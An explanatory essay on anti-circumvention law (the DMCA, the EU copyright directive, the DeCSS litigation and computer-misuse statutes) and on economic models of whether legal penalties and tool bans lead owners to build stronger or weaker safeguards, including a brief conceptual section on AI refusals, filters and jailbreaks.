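# Does outlawing the circumvention of technical safeguards make their owners build stronger ones?

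## What does the law forbid when it forbids circumvention?

Circumvention means getting past a technical safeguard without its owner's permission. Anti-circumvention laws punish people for doing this, or for supplying the tools to do it, whether or not any further harm follows. A technical safeguard is a device, program or trained behaviour that blocks a use its owner does not allow, such as the encryption on a film, the login on a company's server, or a chatbot's refusal to write malware. The best-known anti-circumvention laws date from around 2000 and protect films, music and other copyrighted works, but laws against computer intrusion and pirate television decoders also forbid forms of circumvention. It is unclear how these laws affect the strength of safeguards. Owners may build weaker ones because they can rely on the courts, or stronger ones because legal protection makes the expense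 worthwhile.

### A film disc and three wrongs

In the early 1990s the American film studios considered selling films on digital discs but hesitated, because a digital film can be copied almost perfectly and sent anywhere. *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, reports that in mid-1996 the studios obtained an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS), with help from the electronics and computer industries. Only a player that holds secret keys can show a disc encrypted with CSS, and manufacturers received the keys under a licence that required secrecy. A licensed player displays the film but gives the viewer no way to copy it. The discs went on sale in 1997.

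In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online produced DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Hundreds of websites soon carried it. One belonged to Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers and posted the program with an article about it. Eight film studios sued him and won an order that barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The appeals court upheld the order.

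A person can commit three separate wrongs with such a disc, any one without the others. Copying the film without permission is ordinary copyright infringement. Breaking the encryption is circumvention, and a rule against it is an act ban. A rule against making or supplying a program that breaks the encryption is a tool ban. Corley gave away such a program, DeCSS, and the studios did not need to prove that he had copied any film. The trial judge had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to piracy. The court also held that a buyer's permission to view the film does not include permission to decrypt it. Corley's side had argued that buyers may decrypt the film because they have the studio's authority to watch it, for instance to play it on a computer for which no licensed player exists.

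### The treaty and the two main copyright laws

These bans all stem from the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted in Geneva in December 1996. Article 11 requires countries to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention. It covers "effective" technical measures that authors use to exercise their rights, but only to the extent that those measures restrict acts that neither the author nor the law permits.

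The article does not mention tools. *Brave New World, Ten Years Later* reports that an earlier draft would have banned the manufacture and distribution of circumvention devices, but most delegations rejected it. Hinze wrote the paper as a policy director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers had helped to defend Corley. Some copyright scholars she cites still favour tool bans on practical grounds, because the police cannot easily watch what people do with discs at home but can go after a shop.

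Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to carry out the treaty. The Berkeley law professor Samuelson (1999) argued in *Intellectual Property and the Digital Economy* that the act went further than the treaty required. She described the fight over the bill as very nearly one between Hollywood and Silicon Valley. The technology firms would have accepted a ban on circumvention done to infringe copyright. The film industry wanted, and got, a ban that applies whatever the purpose, with specific exceptions.

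The ban, section 1201, distinguishes two kinds of safeguard. An access control stops people from getting at a work at all, and a copy control stops them from copying it or otherwise infringing the copyright once they have access. The U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) sets out which bans apply to each kind. The last row of the table adds the European rule, described below, which does not distinguish between the two.

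| Safeguard | Act ban? | Tool ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (US) | Yes | Yes |
| Copy control (US) | No, though the copying that follows may infringe copyright | Yes |
| Any "effective" measure (EU) | Yes, if the person knows or should know what they are doing | Yes |

The gap in the second row matters less than it seems, because one safeguard often controls both access and copying. The encryption on film discs does both, so the ban on the act of circumvention covers it.

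The wording of the statute is broad. As printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, it defines circumventing an access control as descrambling, decrypting, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the copyright owner's authority. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention;
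- it has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention;
- its seller markets it for circumvention.

Like the treaty, the section protects only measures that "effectively" control access or protect a right. The trial court in Corley's case did not read that word to exclude a scheme merely because a teenager had broken it.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can order the violator to stop, impound devices and award either the actual losses plus the violator's profits or a sum of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device. It can triple the award against someone who violates the law again within three years of a judgment. Criminal prosecution requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both maximums double for later offences.

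One of the two routes out of the act ban is through the statute's permanent exemptions, which include one for making programs work together, one for encryption research and one for security testing. The last two are a narrow form of research safe harbour, a promise or rule that people who test a safeguard in good faith will not face a lawsuit or prosecution. They are narrow because they carry many conditions. For example, an encryption researcher must first have tried to get permission, and a security tester must have permission from the owner or operator of the computer.

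The other route is a temporary exemption, which the Librarian of Congress can grant every three years on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. The Librarian can exempt users of a particular class of works if the ban is hindering, or is likely to hinder, uses that don't infringe copyright. These exemptions apply only to the act ban. Only Congress can make new exceptions to the tool bans, so some people may lawfully circumvent a safeguard even though nobody may lawfully sell them the tools to do it.

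Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) required member states to put both bans into national law by December 2002. Its ban on tools also covers possessing circumvention devices for commercial purposes. Member states set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The American rulemaking lets certain users break the lock, but under the directive the owner is supposed to open it. If rightholders make no voluntary arrangement for users who benefit from a copyright exception, such as teachers or disabled readers, the state must make sure that they provide one. That duty does not apply to works supplied online, on demand, under contract. In the preamble, the European Union adds that the protection should not hinder research into cryptography. A separate directive covers safeguards on computer programs.

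Neither law requires a copyright owner to make a safeguard strong. The nearest thing to a technical mandate in section 1201 applies instead to makers of analogue video recorders, who had to build machines that respond to a particular copy-control signal. Makers of other electronics generally need not design their products to respond to any given safeguard.

### Laws that protect systems

Laws other than copyright also forbid circumvention. Dusollier (2002), in *Situating legal protections for technological measures in the broader legal landscape*, compiled reports from more than a dozen countries and found bans on defeating technical barriers in pay-television law, telecommunications law, computer-crime law and unfair competition law. The bans differ in what triggers them. Many countries forbade the sale of pirate television decoders, while Japan and French-speaking Belgium forbade unauthorised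 decoding but not the devices. Laws against intercepting telecommunications mostly applied whether or not the sender had encrypted anything, because they protected the secrecy of the message. Switzerland was the exception, as its penal code protected only encrypted services.

Computer-misuse law is the most important of these families for this question. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime, among other things, to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It also lets some victims sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 punishes access that the intruder knows is unauthorized, and a later amendment added an offence of making or supplying tools for it. These laws protect the computer system whether or not it holds copyrighted work, and the basic British offence does not require the intruder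 to copy or damage anything.

Liability under these statutes depends mostly on whether the person had permission, and a safeguard matters largely as evidence that they did not. Countries vary on this point, and the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime lets each state decide whether illegal access requires infringing a security measure.

The two families also overlap. In the U.S. Copyright Office's text of section 1201, the exemptions for encryption research and security testing do not apply to an act that violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher can therefore lose an exemption under copyright law because of the computer used for the test.

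### The safeguards on AI systems

AI safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account controls that work at different points to limit what an AI system will do for a user.

A trained refusal is part of the model itself. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks what the user types or what the main model produces and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Account controls govern who can use the system and how. They include identity checks, usage limits, features open only to approved customers, and suspension for abuse.

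When people use a model through a website or a paid connection, the refusals, filters and account controls all run on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for attacks and change a filter the same day. A downloadable model keeps its refusals, because they are in the weights, but it doesn't include the developer's account controls. The developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. The developer also can't recall or repair copies that people already have, so the strength of the refusals on the day of release is about all the robustness the developer will ever supply for that version.

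A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The three wrongs of the film disc have rough counterparts with AI. One person jailbreaks a model, another publishes the jailbreak for others to use, and a third uses the output to commit fraud. The fraud is a crime under ordinary law. Legislators wrote the copyright and computer-misuse statutes long before chatbots existed, and how far they cover the other two acts is disputed.

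### Two decisions

The owner of something worth protecting has to decide whether to have a safeguard, and then how robust to make it. Robustness is the effort, skill or money needed to circumvent the safeguard. Much of the argument over anti-circumvention law treats these two decisions as one. The U.S. Copyright Office describes section 1201 as encouragement for owners to make more of their works available in digital form. Hinze writes that technical measures no longer had to be unhackable once the law protected them, since owners could rely on the ban. She infers this more from the new legal position than from measurements of what owners did. Both claims could be true, because the Copyright Office's is about releasing works with a legally protected safeguard and Hinze's is about how robust that safeguard has to be.

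Some invented figures show how. Suppose that a strong encryption scheme costs a studio $5 million and prevents all losses from copying. A weak one costs $1 million, but is worthless as long as anyone can buy a decryption program in a shop. A studio with $10 million at stake buys the strong scheme, and a studio with $3 million at stake buys nothing. If a ban then removes decryption programs from shops, the weak scheme prevents nine-tenths of the losses. The larger studio switches to it, because it saves $8 million after costs instead of $5 million, and the smaller studio buys it too. The law would look successful to anyone who only counted the studios using encryption, which rise from one to two, but neither studio now uses the strong scheme.

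In this example legal protection is a substitute for robustness, because owners invest less in robustness when they have more legal protection. With other figures it is a complement, meaning that more protection leads them to invest more. Suppose that without the ban even the strong scheme fails, because one breach spreads to everyone. A studio with $100 million at stake then buys neither. With the ban in place, and both schemes working as well as in the earlier example, it buys the strong one, which saves $95 million after costs, compared with $89 million for the weak one.

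CSS doesn't settle whether outlawing circumvention affects how strong owners make their safeguards. The studios adopted it two years before Congress passed the DMCA, so they didn't make it weak in response to a law already in force. They may have expected a similar law, since Congress was already holding hearings on anti-circumvention bills in 1995.

A legislature can also address robustness directly. It can set a protection threshold, a minimum of strength or care that a safeguard must meet before the law protects it. Or it can impose a robustness duty, which requires the owner or developer to make the safeguard hard to circumvent. Such a duty can exist with or without a ban on circumvention.

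How much this matters to other people depends on the owner's share of the loss, meaning how much of the harm from circumvention falls on whoever decides how strong the safeguard is. The film studios bore nearly all of it. The trial judge in Corley's case found that DeCSS had exposed them to piracy and obliged them to develop costly new safeguards. If the DMCA led a studio to spend less on encryption, that studio would lose the sales and could reverse its decision. When a hospital protects its records with a poor login, however, much of the harm from a break-in falls on patients. Similarly, if someone jailbreaks an AI model and uses it to defraud a stranger, the developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the stranger loses the money and had no say in how strong the filter was.

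## In theory, does punishing circumvention raise or lower investment in robustness?

The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000), an expert committee's report on copyright and digital technology, contains two opposite predictions about how owners would respond to the DMCA, both in an appendix that many committee members endorsed.

The first prediction is that owners would protect their works better. The DMCA makes infringing a work more serious if the owner has locked it, much as a burglar who breaks into a room commits a wrong beyond the theft. Owners therefore have to add a lock to get the extra legal protection, and the committee members thought it reasonable to assume that Congress intended this.

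They also thought the opposite might happen, with owners using weak, poorly tested technology and leaving the police and courts to deal with anyone who got past it. The public would then pay for more of the protection through law enforcement, although industry associations would bear some of the cost of pursuing pirates.

Both predictions can be true at once, because the first is mostly about whether an owner has a safeguard and the second is about how robust it is. Whether robustness rises or falls depends on how much an owner saves by adding a little more, and a law can increase or reduce that saving.

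### A penalty for circumventing

An invented model shows when each prediction holds. It does not come from the literature, and its numbers describe no real product.

Everyone who might circumvent a certain safeguard would gain something by doing so. Most would gain a little and a few would gain a lot. The average gain is 1, and all the costs to circumventors are in the same unit. Robustness, s, is what it costs a person to get past the safeguard. The expected penalty, f, is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A person circumvents if the gain is larger than s + f. If the gains follow an exponential distribution, a standard curve that falls steadily from many small values to a few large ones, the share of people who circumvent is

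e^−(s + f)

where e is about 2.72. With no robustness and no penalty, everyone circumvents. Each extra unit of either one cuts the share to about 37% of what it was.

The owner loses 100 if everyone circumvents, and proportionately less if fewer people do. Each unit of robustness costs the owner 20. The owner therefore chooses s to minimize 100 × e^−(s + f) + 20s, adding robustness until the last bit saves only as much as it costs. At that point, 20% of people circumvent, and s + f equals the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61.

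Without a penalty, the owner chooses robustness of 1.61. This costs the owner 52 in total, 32 for robustness and 20 in losses. Suppose a legislature then introduces an expected penalty of 0.5, half the average gain. The owner still wants robustness plus the expected penalty (s + f) to equal 1.61, so robustness drops to 1.11. The share of people who circumvent stays at 20%, and the owner's total cost falls by 10, to 42.

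The offset is complete only because every unit of robustness costs the same. If each unit instead costs more than the last, with a total cost of 10s², the same penalty still leads the owner to reduce robustness, from 1.33 to 1.06, but it now deters enough people that circumvention falls from 27% to 21%.

### A ban on tools

Banning circumvention tools takes ready-made programs off the market, which makes the safeguard itself harder to get past because people have to work out a method for themselves. A penalty for circumvention, by contrast, adds the same deterrent whether the safeguard is strong or weak.

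Suppose that a ban on circumvention tools doubles the effort needed to overcome each unit of robustness, s, so that the share of people who circumvent the safeguard is e^(−2s). If each unit costs the owner 20, the owner reduces s from 1.61 to 1.15, and circumvention falls from 20% to 10%. The owner invests less in robustness, but the effort needed to circumvent the safeguard still rises from 1.61 to 2.30.

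A ban on circumvention tools has two opposing effects on investment in robustness. Each unit of robustness deters more people than before, which encourages the owner to invest more, but fewer people remain to be deterred, which encourages the owner to invest less. In this model, a ban that doubles the effort of circumvention raises investment if more than half of the potential circumventors were getting through before, and lowers it if fewer than half were. For example, if robustness costs 80 a unit, an owner chooses 0.22 units without the ban, and 80% of people get through. With the ban, the owner chooses 0.46 units and 40% get through, so the ban complements robustness.

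When robustness costs 120 a unit, an owner without a tool ban builds none, because even the first bit costs more than it saves. With the ban, the owner builds 0.26 units. This fits the committee's first prediction, since the owner builds a safeguard only because of the law, although 60% of people still get past it.

### An owner who bears part of the loss

All these owners bear the whole loss from circumvention, and the film studios bore nearly all of it. An owner might instead bear 30% of the loss while other people bear the rest. If robustness costs 20 a unit, this owner chooses robustness of 0.41, and 67% of people circumvent. Someone who counted the whole loss would choose 1.61, and only 20% would circumvent.

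With an expected penalty of 0.5, the owner stops investing in robustness, and 61% of people circumvent. About four-fifths of the penalty replaces robustness that the owner would have provided anyway, so the loss to other people falls only from 47 to 42. A tool ban does much better in this case, raising robustness to 0.55 and halving circumvention to 33%, because the safeguard was stopping so few people to begin with.

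Zero robustness here means a token safeguard, such as a password that everyone knows. Getting past it takes no effort but still counts as circumvention. The owner could not rely on one if the law protected only safeguards of some minimum strength.

| Owner's share of the loss | Cost of a unit of robustness | Law | Robustness chosen | Share who circumvent | Owner's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
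| All | 20 | None | 1.61 | 20% | 52 |
| All | 20 | Penalty of 0.5 | 1.11 | 20% | 42 |
| All | 20 | Tool ban | 1.15 | 10% | 33 |
| All | 80 | None | 0.22 | 80% | 98 |
| All | 80 | Tool ban | 0.46 | 40% | 77 |
| 30% | 20 | None | 0.41 | 67% | 28 |
| 30% | 20 | Penalty of 0.5 | 0 | 61% | 18 |
| 30% | 20 | Tool ban | 0.55 | 33% | 21 |

### When a penalty raises robustness

The penalty lowers robustness in every row of the table, but that is a result of the exponential curve. For the general case, let L be the loss if everyone circumvents, C(s) the cost of robustness, and g the density of circumventors' gains, which measures how many people have a gain near a given level. The owner adds robustness until

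L × g(s + f) = C′(s)

The left side is what the owner saves by deterring the people who are just on the margin of circumventing, and the right side is the cost of the last bit of robustness. Suppose that costs are convex, meaning that each unit costs at least as much as the one before. A small increase in the penalty then changes robustness, per unit of penalty, by

L × g′(s + f) / [C″(s) − L × g′(s + f)]

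The denominator is positive at the owner's cost-minimizing choice, so the fraction's sign depends on g′, the slope of the density. Robustness rises with the penalty only where the density increases with the hurdle, so that each further bit of robustness deters more people than the last. With an exponential distribution, the density falls everywhere, so a penalty can only reduce robustness.

In practice, people's gains from circumvention may be similar. Suppose that everyone would gain almost exactly 3 and that robustness costs 40 a unit. Without a penalty, the owner must spend 120 to stop them, which is more than the 100 at stake, so the owner builds nothing. With an expected penalty of 1, robustness of 2 is enough, and the owner buys it for 80. With a penalty of 2, the owner needs robustness of only 1. The first unit of penalty raises robustness from 0 to 2, and the second lowers it to 1.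 Legal protection can therefore raise investment in robustness when a country first introduces it and lower investment when the country increases it.

### Locks, thieves and hackers

Economists have studied the same choice for burglary. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) models households that decide how much to spend on protecting their property. It shows that a victim's reasons for taking precautions differ from society's. The model has no police or courts, so it can't show whether people spend less on protection when the state punishes thieves more.

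Shavell distinguishes three effects of precautions against burglary. Iron bars on a window may send a burglar to another house, which Shavell calls diversion. A hidden safe can't divert a burglar, since he doesn't know about it, but it reduces what he takes once inside. If every household buys a safe, burglary becomes less profitable and burglars do less of it, which is deterrence. A household acting alone ignores deterrence because one safe barely changes how profitable burglary is. Households therefore buy fewer hidden precautions than they would if they decided together. They may buy too many visible ones or too few, depending on whether diversion or deterrence is larger.

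Shavell then considers what would be best for everyone, including thieves. He treats stolen goods as a transfer from victim to thief, so society loses only what victims spend on precautions and the effort thieves put in. By this standard, victims who decide together spend too much, because they count every reduction in thieves' takings as a benefit, while society benefits only when thieves put in less effort. Victims who decide separately may spend too much or too little.

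The studios' choice of CSS resembles the collective case. They adopted one scheme together, so it could not divert pirates from one studio's discs to another's.

Shavell's standard also supports the argument that anti-circumvention law spares both sides a wasteful arms race. Owners spend money on stronger safeguards, circumventors spend effort getting past them, and much of what each side spends only cancels out what the other spends. In the first version of the invented model, the penalty saved the owner 10, and the 20% who still circumvented needed less effort. If circumvention only moves money from studios to viewers, the drop in robustness is a gain by Shavell's standard.

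That is true only if enforcing the law costs less than the two sides save, and the National Research Council's committee members pointed out that the public pays much of that cost. The harm also has to be a transfer, which it isn't when an intruder shuts down a hospital's computers, because nobody receives what the hospital loses. Shavell acknowledges that if stolen property counts as a social cost and the thieves' own costs don't, the best level of precautions is the higher one that victims would choose together. The case for saving money on robustness is therefore stronger for films than for medical records.

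Ben-Shahar and Harel (1995) argue in *Blaming the Victim* that victims' precautions can either substitute for the government's efforts or complement them, and that victims left to themselves usually don't take the right amount. They propose a rule of "contributory fault" in criminal law, under which the offender gets a lighter sentence if the victim was careless. Victims then have a reason to take care, because carelessness loses them some of the state's protection. In the invented model, f would then depend on s, and an owner who cut robustness would no longer be protected by the full penalty.

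Car theft provides some of the best evidence on private precautions. Lojack is a hidden device that lets the police track a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so each installation protects other people's cars too. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, linked Lojack to a sharp fall in car theft in central cities. They estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and that in high-crime areas the social benefit of one more device could be as much as 15 times its social cost. Like the owner who bears 30% of the loss, drivers bought far too few because they had little reason to consider other people's losses.

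*Hackers, Users, Information Security* (Png, Tang and Wang, 2006) comes closest to addressing whether enforcement makes people careless. In its model, computer users decide how much effort to put into fixing flaws in their software, and a hacker decides how hard to attack. When the authorities catch hackers more often, the hacker attacks less. Users are then in less danger and put less effort into fixing flaws, so each remaining attack is more likely to succeed.

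The paper is inconsistent about which effect is larger. One of its formal propositions is that the overall rate of successful attacks falls as enforcement increases, but its table of results lists the effect on that rate as ambiguous. In both the proposition and the table, users take less care as enforcement increases.

That result assumes that people adjust their precautions to the danger, which they may not do. The same paper cites an experiment by Boss (2005) in which the risk of attack had no significant effect on whether people intended to take precautions. If people ignore the risk, they won't take fewer precautions when it falls. A film studio or a software company probably watches its losses more closely than a home computer user does, so the model may suit such firms better than the users it describes.

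### Prices and paying customers

An owner can also respond to circumvention by lowering the price. In the model in *Digital Rights Management and the Pricing of Digital Products* (Park and Scotchmer, 2005), a customer buys a legitimate copy if it costs less than getting past the safeguard. The vendor therefore can't charge more than the cost of circumvention, and has to build a stronger safeguard to charge a higher price.

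Suppose the most that each customer would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With perfect copyright enforcement, a single vendor charges 0.5 and half the customers buy. To charge that much under the threat of circumvention, the vendor would need a safeguard that costs 0.5 to get past, but the last increase in strength would cost more than it earned. In Park and Scotchmer's worked example, the vendor instead builds a safeguard that costs 0.25 to get past and charges 0.25. Three-quarters of the customers buy, and nobody circumvents. Profit in each period falls from 0.25 to 0.175. Unlike a copyright, though, a technical safeguard doesn't expire, so the vendor may still earn more in the long run.

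An owner may therefore choose a moderate safeguard because it suits a moderate price. Park and Scotchmer's model has no penalty for individual circumventors, but one is easy to add. If the cost of a safeguard rises smoothly with its strength, the penalty again leads the owner to build a weaker safeguard, and also to charge a higher price.

Stronger protection can also make a product worse for paying customers. *Managing Digital Piracy* (Sundararajan, 2003) gives the example of music discs that Sony and other labels introduced in 2002. The labels designed them not to play on personal computers, but a substantial fraction also failed in ordinary players. In the paper's model, stronger protection lowers the quality of pirated copies, but past some point it also lowers the quality of the legitimate product. A seller who can charge different customers different prices always does best with less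 protection than would maximise the difference in quality between the legitimate product and pirated copies.

Sundararajan also considers a safeguard that hackers gradually wear down. The seller's best response may be to strengthen or weaken it, depending on which parts of the protection are most vulnerable. So if owners adopt weaker safeguards after a country bans circumvention, the ban isn't necessarily the cause. They may have found that stronger safeguards were driving customers away.

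### When one break serves everyone

In the invented model, each person has to get past the safeguard separately, but with digital works one person can often do it for everyone. The National Research Council's committee members noted that a circumvention technique spreads widely and very quickly once it reaches the internet. Their example was Windows Media Audio, a Microsoft music format that could restrict a file to one computer or a set number of plays. Software that removed the restrictions began to circulate almost instantly. DeCSS spread similarly.

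The owner's calculation changes if one person's success breaks the safeguard for everyone. Suppose that 1,000 people might try, that gains still follow the exponential curve, and that robustness still costs 20 a unit. For an even chance that nobody succeeds, the owner needs robustness of about 7.3, which costs about 145. Only 100 is at stake, so the owner builds nothing. An expected penalty of 0.5 for each act reduces the cost to about 135, which is still too much.

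A tool ban would have a far greater effect if it stopped people from sharing ways around the safeguard. Each person would have to get past the safeguard alone, as in the first version of the model, and the owner would choose robustness of 1.61. The ban would then strongly complement robustness.

Park and Scotchmer rely on such a ban. They assume that individuals can circumvent a safeguard undetected, but that the DMCA keeps them from sharing the unlocked content or selling tools, because those activities are easy to detect. If that assumption is wrong, a single website beyond the reach of the courts is enough to undo the law's effect. One break then serves everyone, so the owner has no reason to build more than the token safeguard the law requires. How much robustness a tool ban encourages therefore depends less on its severity than on whether it stops tools and unlocked content from spreading.

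Park and Scotchmer point out that a safeguard shared by several owners is cheaper to set up than separate ones but more attractive to hackers, since a single hack opens more content. A shared system, such as CSS, therefore has to be stronger than a separate one.

### How large is the penalty in practice?

The arguments about penalties so far all depend on the size of f, which is probably small for most individuals. If one circumventor in 10,000 had to pay the $2,500 that the DMCA allows for each act, the expected penalty would be 25 cents. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but Park and Scotchmer treat the risk to private individuals as nil. Third Way, an American think tank that wants stronger enforcement, says in *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* that computer criminals operate with "near impunity".

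In the model, an owner never reduces robustness by more than the penalty f, so a penalty too small to deter anyone can't justify much complacency either. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by critics of anti-circumvention law, that it both deters nobody and makes owners complacent.

Both criticisms can be right if owners overestimate the penalty. The first owner in the table, for example, believes that the expected penalty is 0.5 when it is really zero. This owner builds robustness of 1.11, and 33% of people circumvent the safeguard instead of the 20% that the owner expected. The law has weakened the safeguard without deterring anyone. An owner who bears the whole loss will see this in the accounts and can correct it, but one who bears little of the loss may never notice.

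Several studies have tried to measure whether enforcement deters attacks on computers. They are useful here because they show how attackers respond to the risk of punishment, but they don't measure circumvention of copyright safeguards, and some cover attacks that overwhelm a system without getting past a login.

Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, searched the news for reports of investigations, arrests, prosecutions and convictions of hackers. They found 192 in 15 countries between January 2004 and June 2006, 73 of them in the United States. They then compared the number of attacks from each country in the week before and after each report with the number at other times, controlling for unemployment, the number of internet users and newly published software flaws. The attack data came from a network of sensors run by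 the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

Enforcement at home had little measurable effect. In the main estimate, a report of enforcement was associated with 1.43% fewer attacks from the same country, but the standard error of 4.75 percentage points is too large to rule out either a fall of about a tenth or a modest rise. American enforcement, however, was associated with 14% more attacks from the other 14 countries. The researchers conclude that attackers moved their operations abroad, which implies that the American cases worried them.

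This result calls for caution. The sensors located attacks only by the attacking machine's internet address, and someone in another country might have been controlling the machine. The 15-day periods around the 73 American reports add up to more days than the study covers, so they overlap heavily. The comparison is therefore largely between busy and quiet stretches of American enforcement, and anything else that differed between those stretches could affect it. The result also shrinks by about half, to 7%, when the researchers count only the week after each report.

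A second method compared the actual number of attacks in each country with the number predicted without the enforcement. It worked for only nine countries. In four of them, the United States, Britain, Italy and Sweden, attacks fell by an average of 12% around the reports. Those four accounted for more than two-thirds of the nine countries' enforcement actions and 86% of their prison sentences. The effect in the other five was unclear. Perhaps frequent prison sentences reduce attacks more than occasional prosecutions, which may have little effect, but four countries are too few to establish that.

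The Convention on Cybercrime commits its members to outlaw certain attacks and to help each other investigate them. Hui, Kim and Wang studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), enforcing the convention was associated with an average fall of 11.8% in attacks on computers in a country, and a fall of up to 68.7% in countries that had accepted the whole convention.

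Twelve of the 23 countries that had signed did so with reservations, which are opt-outs from particular duties such as preserving computer data for foreign investigators. Attacks in those countries did not decline, and attacks in countries outside the convention increased. In an earlier working paper, Wang and Kim (2009) had counted the attacks that came from each of 62 countries between 2003 and 2007. They estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks from a country by 16% to 25%.

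These figures suggest a larger effect than the study of news reports does, perhaps because cooperation raises the risk for attackers who operate from another country. But countries choose whether to join, and those that accept every duty may also be improving their policing and computer security in other ways. The 68.7% figure is an upper estimate for a small group of countries.

Warnings seem to be less effective than cooperation between police forces. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven online advertising campaigns that European police forces ran in 2021 and 2022 to make people at risk of offending more aware of cybercrime. They compared denial-of-service attacks in six countries and found mixed effects, with no clear reduction in attacks.

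None of these studies measured whether computer owners changed their safeguards in response. The displacement they report still matters to owners, because it means a national law raises f for some attackers and not for others. Suppose half of the potential circumventors in the first version of the model live abroad and don't face the penalty of 0.5. The owner reduces robustness from 1.61 to 1.39, and 20% of people still circumvent overall. The share falls to 15% at home but rises to 25% abroad, because people there face a weaker safeguard and no penalty.

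## How strong must a safeguard be before the law protects it?

A law that protects every safeguard, however weak, gives owners no reason to build a strong one. Protecting only adequate safeguards gives them a reason to meet that standard, but not to exceed it. The earlier model shows how much difference this threshold can make.

The owner who bears 30% of the loss stops investing in robustness when an expected penalty of 0.5 protects every safeguard. If the penalty instead applies only when the safeguard has robustness of at least 0.8, the owner can stay at 0.41, the level chosen with no law, at a total cost of 28, or build to 0.8 at a total cost of 24 (16 for robustness and 8 in losses). The owner therefore builds to 0.8, and circumvention falls from 67% to 27%.

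| Robustness needed for protection | Robustness chosen | Share who circumvent | Owner's total cost | Loss to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.41 | 67% | 28 | 47 |
| None (any lock) | 0 | 61% | 18 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 45% | 19 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 27% | 24 | 19 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 20% | 28 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 0.41 | 67% | 28 | 47 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the owner builds a safeguard of strength 0.3, weaker than the 0.41 they would build with no law, although the penalty still reduces circumvention. If the threshold is above about 1.1, reaching it costs more than the legal protection is worth, so the owner builds only to 0.41.

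A threshold's effect depends on how much of the loss the owner bears. An owner who bears the whole loss builds robustness of 1.11 under this penalty anyway, so a threshold of 0.8 changes nothing. An owner who bears only a tenth of the loss won't meet a threshold of 0.3, because meeting it would cost 10.5 in total, while building no robustness and accepting the losses costs 10. The owners whose poor safeguards do the most harm to other people therefore have the least incentive to meet a threshold.

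### What "effective" means in American copyright law

Section 1201 defines "effectively" by how a measure works rather than how strong it is. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password fits that definition even if it is easy to guess.

The defendants in the DVD case, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, argued that CSS was too weak for the law to protect. The trial judge, Kaplan (2000), rejected this because a player needed licensed keys to show a disc, so CSS met the law's definition whether its encryption was strong or weak. He also thought the defendants' reading would protect only safeguards that nobody can break, which don't need protecting.

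That last point is right about a law that protects only unbreakable safeguards, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that would exclude weak safeguards and still protect good ones that someone eventually breaks. Kaplan didn't need to consider such a threshold, because the definition settled the case.

American courts do exclude some safeguards, but for a different reason. Lexmark's printers checked whether Lexmark had made the toner cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that let other firms' cartridges pass the check. Lexmark claimed that the check controlled access to the copyrighted software in the printer. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who had bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front.

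Other appeals courts have followed. The Ninth Circuit considered software that kept automated players out of the online game World of Warcraft. Chambers (2026), a legal directory, says the court protected the parts of the game on the publisher's servers, but not the parts that players could reach without going through the software. The Fifth Circuit refused to protect a USB key for a database of drilling data, because people could open the database with an ordinary open-source program.

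These decisions set a very low threshold. A safeguard is only as robust as the easiest way around it. If everyone has an easy way around it, its robustness is zero and section 1201 doesn't apply. An owner who wants protection therefore has to close the open routes, but can use the same weak safeguard on each of them.

In a 2004 case, a company used someone else's password to enter a competitor's website, and a New York court held that this was not circumvention. Saylor (2026) explains in *UMG Recordings, Inc., et al. v. Suno Inc., et al*, a decision of a federal court in Massachusetts, that the company had used the password system in the normal way but without permission. An owner whose customers share their passwords must therefore rely on other laws, such as those on computer misuse.

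### When everyone has the tool

A safeguard can meet the definition when it goes on sale and become useless later. In May 2007 the Helsinki District Court ruled in a criminal case that CSS was no longer "effective" under Finnish law. Välimäki (2009), a defence lawyer in the case, wrote about the litigation.

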